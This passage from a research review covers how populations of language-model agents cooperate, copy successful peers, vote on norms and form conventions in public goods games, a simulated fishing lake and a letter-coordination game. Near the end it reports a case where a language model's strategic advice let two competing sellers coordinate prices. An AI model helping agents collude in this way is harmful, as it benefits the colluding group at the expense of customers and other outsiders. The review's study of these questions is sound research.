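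In the comparison between companies, each company's model also turned its own strategies into code, so some differences might only reflect programming skill. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Not a Monolith*, removed this problem by having GPT-5.4 Mini write the code for four Chinese models. Cooperation was the most common outcome in six of twelve combinations and neutrality in the other six, but when a different model wrote the code, cooperation was the most common in nine. The difference between cooperative and neutral outcomes matters little here, because a neutral takeover also leads to cooperation. With the plainest prompt, neutral strategies from all four laboratories cooperated with one another practically every time.

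With that prompt and a balanced start, aggression took over in 1% of runs for Qwen3-Max and 9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The average was 5% for both the four Chinese models and the four Western ones, so whether a model is Chinese or Western is a poor guide to how it will behave.

It is unclear why these results look so much better than those of Willis and colleagues. The copying processes and the models differ, but group size probably matters too, since rules like tit-for-tat work less well in larger groups. A player who sees only that 40 of 63 others contributed cannot single out the free riders.

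### Changing the game before anyone copies

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether different rules could make cooperation profitable for selfish agents. In four social dilemmas, each played only once, the six models consistently defected. The researchers then added one of four mechanisms, which let agents play repeatedly with the same partner, see a new partner's record, hand their decision to a mediator, or sign a contract that moved payments between them.

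Suppose the four players in the running example agree to a contract under which anyone who keeps their money pays 6 units to each player who contributes. A free rider among three contributors then ends up with 26 units instead of 44, and the contributors with 30 each instead of 24. The group's total is still 116, because the contract only moves money between players. Contributing now leaves a player 6 units better off whatever the others do. Contributors also always earn 4 units more than free riders in the same group, so an agent that copies the highest earner in its group will contribute.

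A mediator could promise to contribute on behalf of all four players if they all delegate to it, and otherwise to contribute nothing for those who do. Each player earns 32 units if everyone delegates, whereas a player who does not delegate can earn at most 20.

Contracts and mediation worked best in the experiments, while cooperation from repeated play fell drastically when partners kept changing. Tewolde and colleagues also used the replicator equation to simulate populations in which higher earners become more common. As in the prisoner's dilemma simulations, no agent observed another's success. Selection for high payoffs significantly increased cooperation under the mechanisms, although it favours defection in the original games. So copying successful agents can help a group if someone first ensures that contributors are the ones who succeed.

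### Watching peers or voting on a norm

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) placed agents around a simulated lake without telling them how their catch would affect the fish stock. Agents decided how hard to fish, ate a fixed amount each round, and could punish others at a loss to themselves. A run ended when the fish ran out or the first agent starved, so agents could fail by fishing too little as well as too much. The longest runs lasted 50 rounds.

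Agents could learn in two ways. They read short descriptions of what some randomly chosen peers had done and how they had fared, but nobody gave them a peer's strategy. They could also each propose a norm in a sentence or so and vote on the proposals, and the winning norm went to everyone. The researchers removed one or both of these for three of the models:

| What agents had | Average survival in rounds |
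|---|---|
| Neither | 16.2 |
| Peers' results only | 17.6 |
| Voting only | 27.1 |
| Both | about 23 (implied by the overall average) |

Seeing peers' results made little difference without a vote, probably because, as in the public goods game, an agent that catches a lot looks successful now, while the damage to the stock appears later and affects everyone. When all agents began with selfish instructions, societies that voted without seeing peers' results survived for 38 rounds on average. Social learning did better in some settings, such as when agents began with altruistic instructions. Gupta and colleagues suggest that it helps where short-term success goes with long-term sustainability.

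How well voting worked also depended on the model. With voting alone, societies of GPT-4o agents lasted 17 rounds on average, while those of the other two models lasted 32. Voting also differs from imitation, because agents learn from a vote what the group demands, not what its members do.

An agent at this lake can universalise only if it knows how fast the fish grow back, which Gupta and colleagues deliberately withheld. If the lake can hold 100 fish, then in the richer of the two environments, 50 fish left after a harvest would add 0.6 × 50 × (1 − 50/100) = 15 more before the next one. Ten agents could then take 1.5 fish each at every harvest forever. In the harsher environment, where the growth rate is 0.2 instead of 0.6, they could take only 0.5 each.

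*Cooperate or Collapse* used a prompt that told agents how much each could catch without emptying the lake if everyone caught the same amount. Gupta and colleagues report that this improved cooperation. The prompt combines a way of reasoning with a fact about the lake, so the improvement may come from either. Telling some agents only the safe catch, without mentioning what would happen if everyone exceeded it, would help to separate the two effects.

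### Conventions and committed minorities

The best-known test of conformity among language-model agents is a coordination game. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 agents meet in random pairs and choose a letter from a list of ten. Both agents gained 100 points if they chose the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see both players' choices and its own score from each of its last five encounters. Its prompt didn't mention a wider population or show what the majority was choosing.

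Whole populations nevertheless settled on one letter, usually within 15 rounds. The researchers examined how this happened in a version with two letters, Q and M, using the model Llama 3.1. After one successful encounter, agents repeated their letter 99.4% of the time. After a failure, they switched 97.3% of the time. With only two letters, switching after a failure is the same as copying the partner, so these results can't show which the agents were doing.

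Populations favoured some letters over others even when their members had no initial preference. Without any memory, a Llama 3.1 agent chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. After two failures, however, an agent that had played M and then Q returned to M 85% of the time, while an agent that had played Q and then M returned to Q only 45% of the time. Over many encounters, this asymmetry usually led the whole population to M. Testing individual agents before they had any history would not have revealed the bias.

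Ashery and colleagues then took populations that already agreed on a letter and added committed agents, which always used the other one. The share of committed agents needed to convert everyone ranged from 2% with Llama 3 to 67% with Llama 2. In a population of 48, 2% is a single agent. It took more committed agents to overturn a letter that the model favoured, and some Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the less favoured letter without any. In comparable experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%.

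Critics objected that the behaviour of these populations can't be distinguished from data leakage, since the models might be repeating something they learned in training. They also called it trivial that an agent sticks to a word that has just worked. The *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) defends the rules as standard in the field and points to the uneven choice of letters and the tipping points. Those results are harder to dismiss as trivial, and published work on such games is unlikely to have taught a model to prefer M to Q. But a model may well have read that groups in these games reach agreement, so the agreement itself is weaker evidence. Vallinder and Hughes raise a similar worry about familiar games, and Gupta and colleagues hid the payoff rule partly for this reason.

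Unless others contribute conditionally, a committed minority has less influence in a public goods game, because free riding stays profitable however many contributors join. Willis and colleagues' programs often contributed conditionally. In their public goods game, the welfare of groups running Claude or GPT programs fell sharply once the share of Collective programs dropped to about 40%. Near that point, a few more free riders could have a large effect on welfare.

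### Design choices

Whoever runs a population of agents decides what the agents can see of one another, starting with which payoffs to show, if any. None of these experiments varied only the kind of payoff that copiers saw. Gupta and colleagues came closest when they removed peers' results, which sometimes helped societies that could vote. This fits the finding that people contribute less when they can see what others earn, but that finding may not apply to language models.

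A more ambitious proposal is to display each agent's payoff minus the harm it does to others, which would rank contributors above free riders in the running example. If the agents are fixed programs like those of Willis and colleagues, a designer can calculate the harm a free rider does by replaying the game with a contributor in its place. This requires a reliable simulation of how the other agents would respond, which a designer may have for a laboratory game but not for an open market.

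The choice of comparison group has more evidence behind it, but that evidence is indirect. Willis and colleagues give the example of many assistants sharing a rate-limited service, which slows down for everyone if they all use it heavily. Their results suggest dividing the allowance among groups of four instead of 64. But the smaller groups also gave contributors more in return, and users in both cases compared themselves with the whole population. The experiment therefore can't show whether keeping one large pool and changing only whom the users copy would help. Copying from groups with a high average payoff, as Wang and colleagues' simulated agents did, remains untested in these populations.

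Designers also choose what agents pass on. A full written strategy preserves rarely used rules, such as when to stop helping a free rider, while a recommendation of a model leaves the new user with whatever strategy that model writes. This favours passing on full strategies, but nobody has compared the two in the same game. People can also read written strategies and reject dangerous ones before using them, as Willis and colleagues propose.

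Copying a text word for word would prevent drift, but also improvement. A designer who allows rewriting can run a neutral population alongside the real one, as Pilgrim and colleagues did, to see which way the text drifts without selection. Their market also shows why it is useful to check for traits that nobody is paying for. In a population that fishes from a lake, for instance, it would be sensible to track the fish stock as well as the catch. Ashery and colleagues recommend testing whole groups of agents for bias, because their populations developed preferences that individual agents lacked.

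Successful cooperation can be a problem for outsiders. Pilgrim and colleagues cite an experiment in which one language model wrote strategic advice for two competing sellers, who used it to coordinate their prices. This was good for the group of sellers by the working definition. An agent that copied the advice because of its results would spread it to other markets. Vallinder and Hughes leave open how to build agents that learn to cooperate when this benefits society but refuse to collude.
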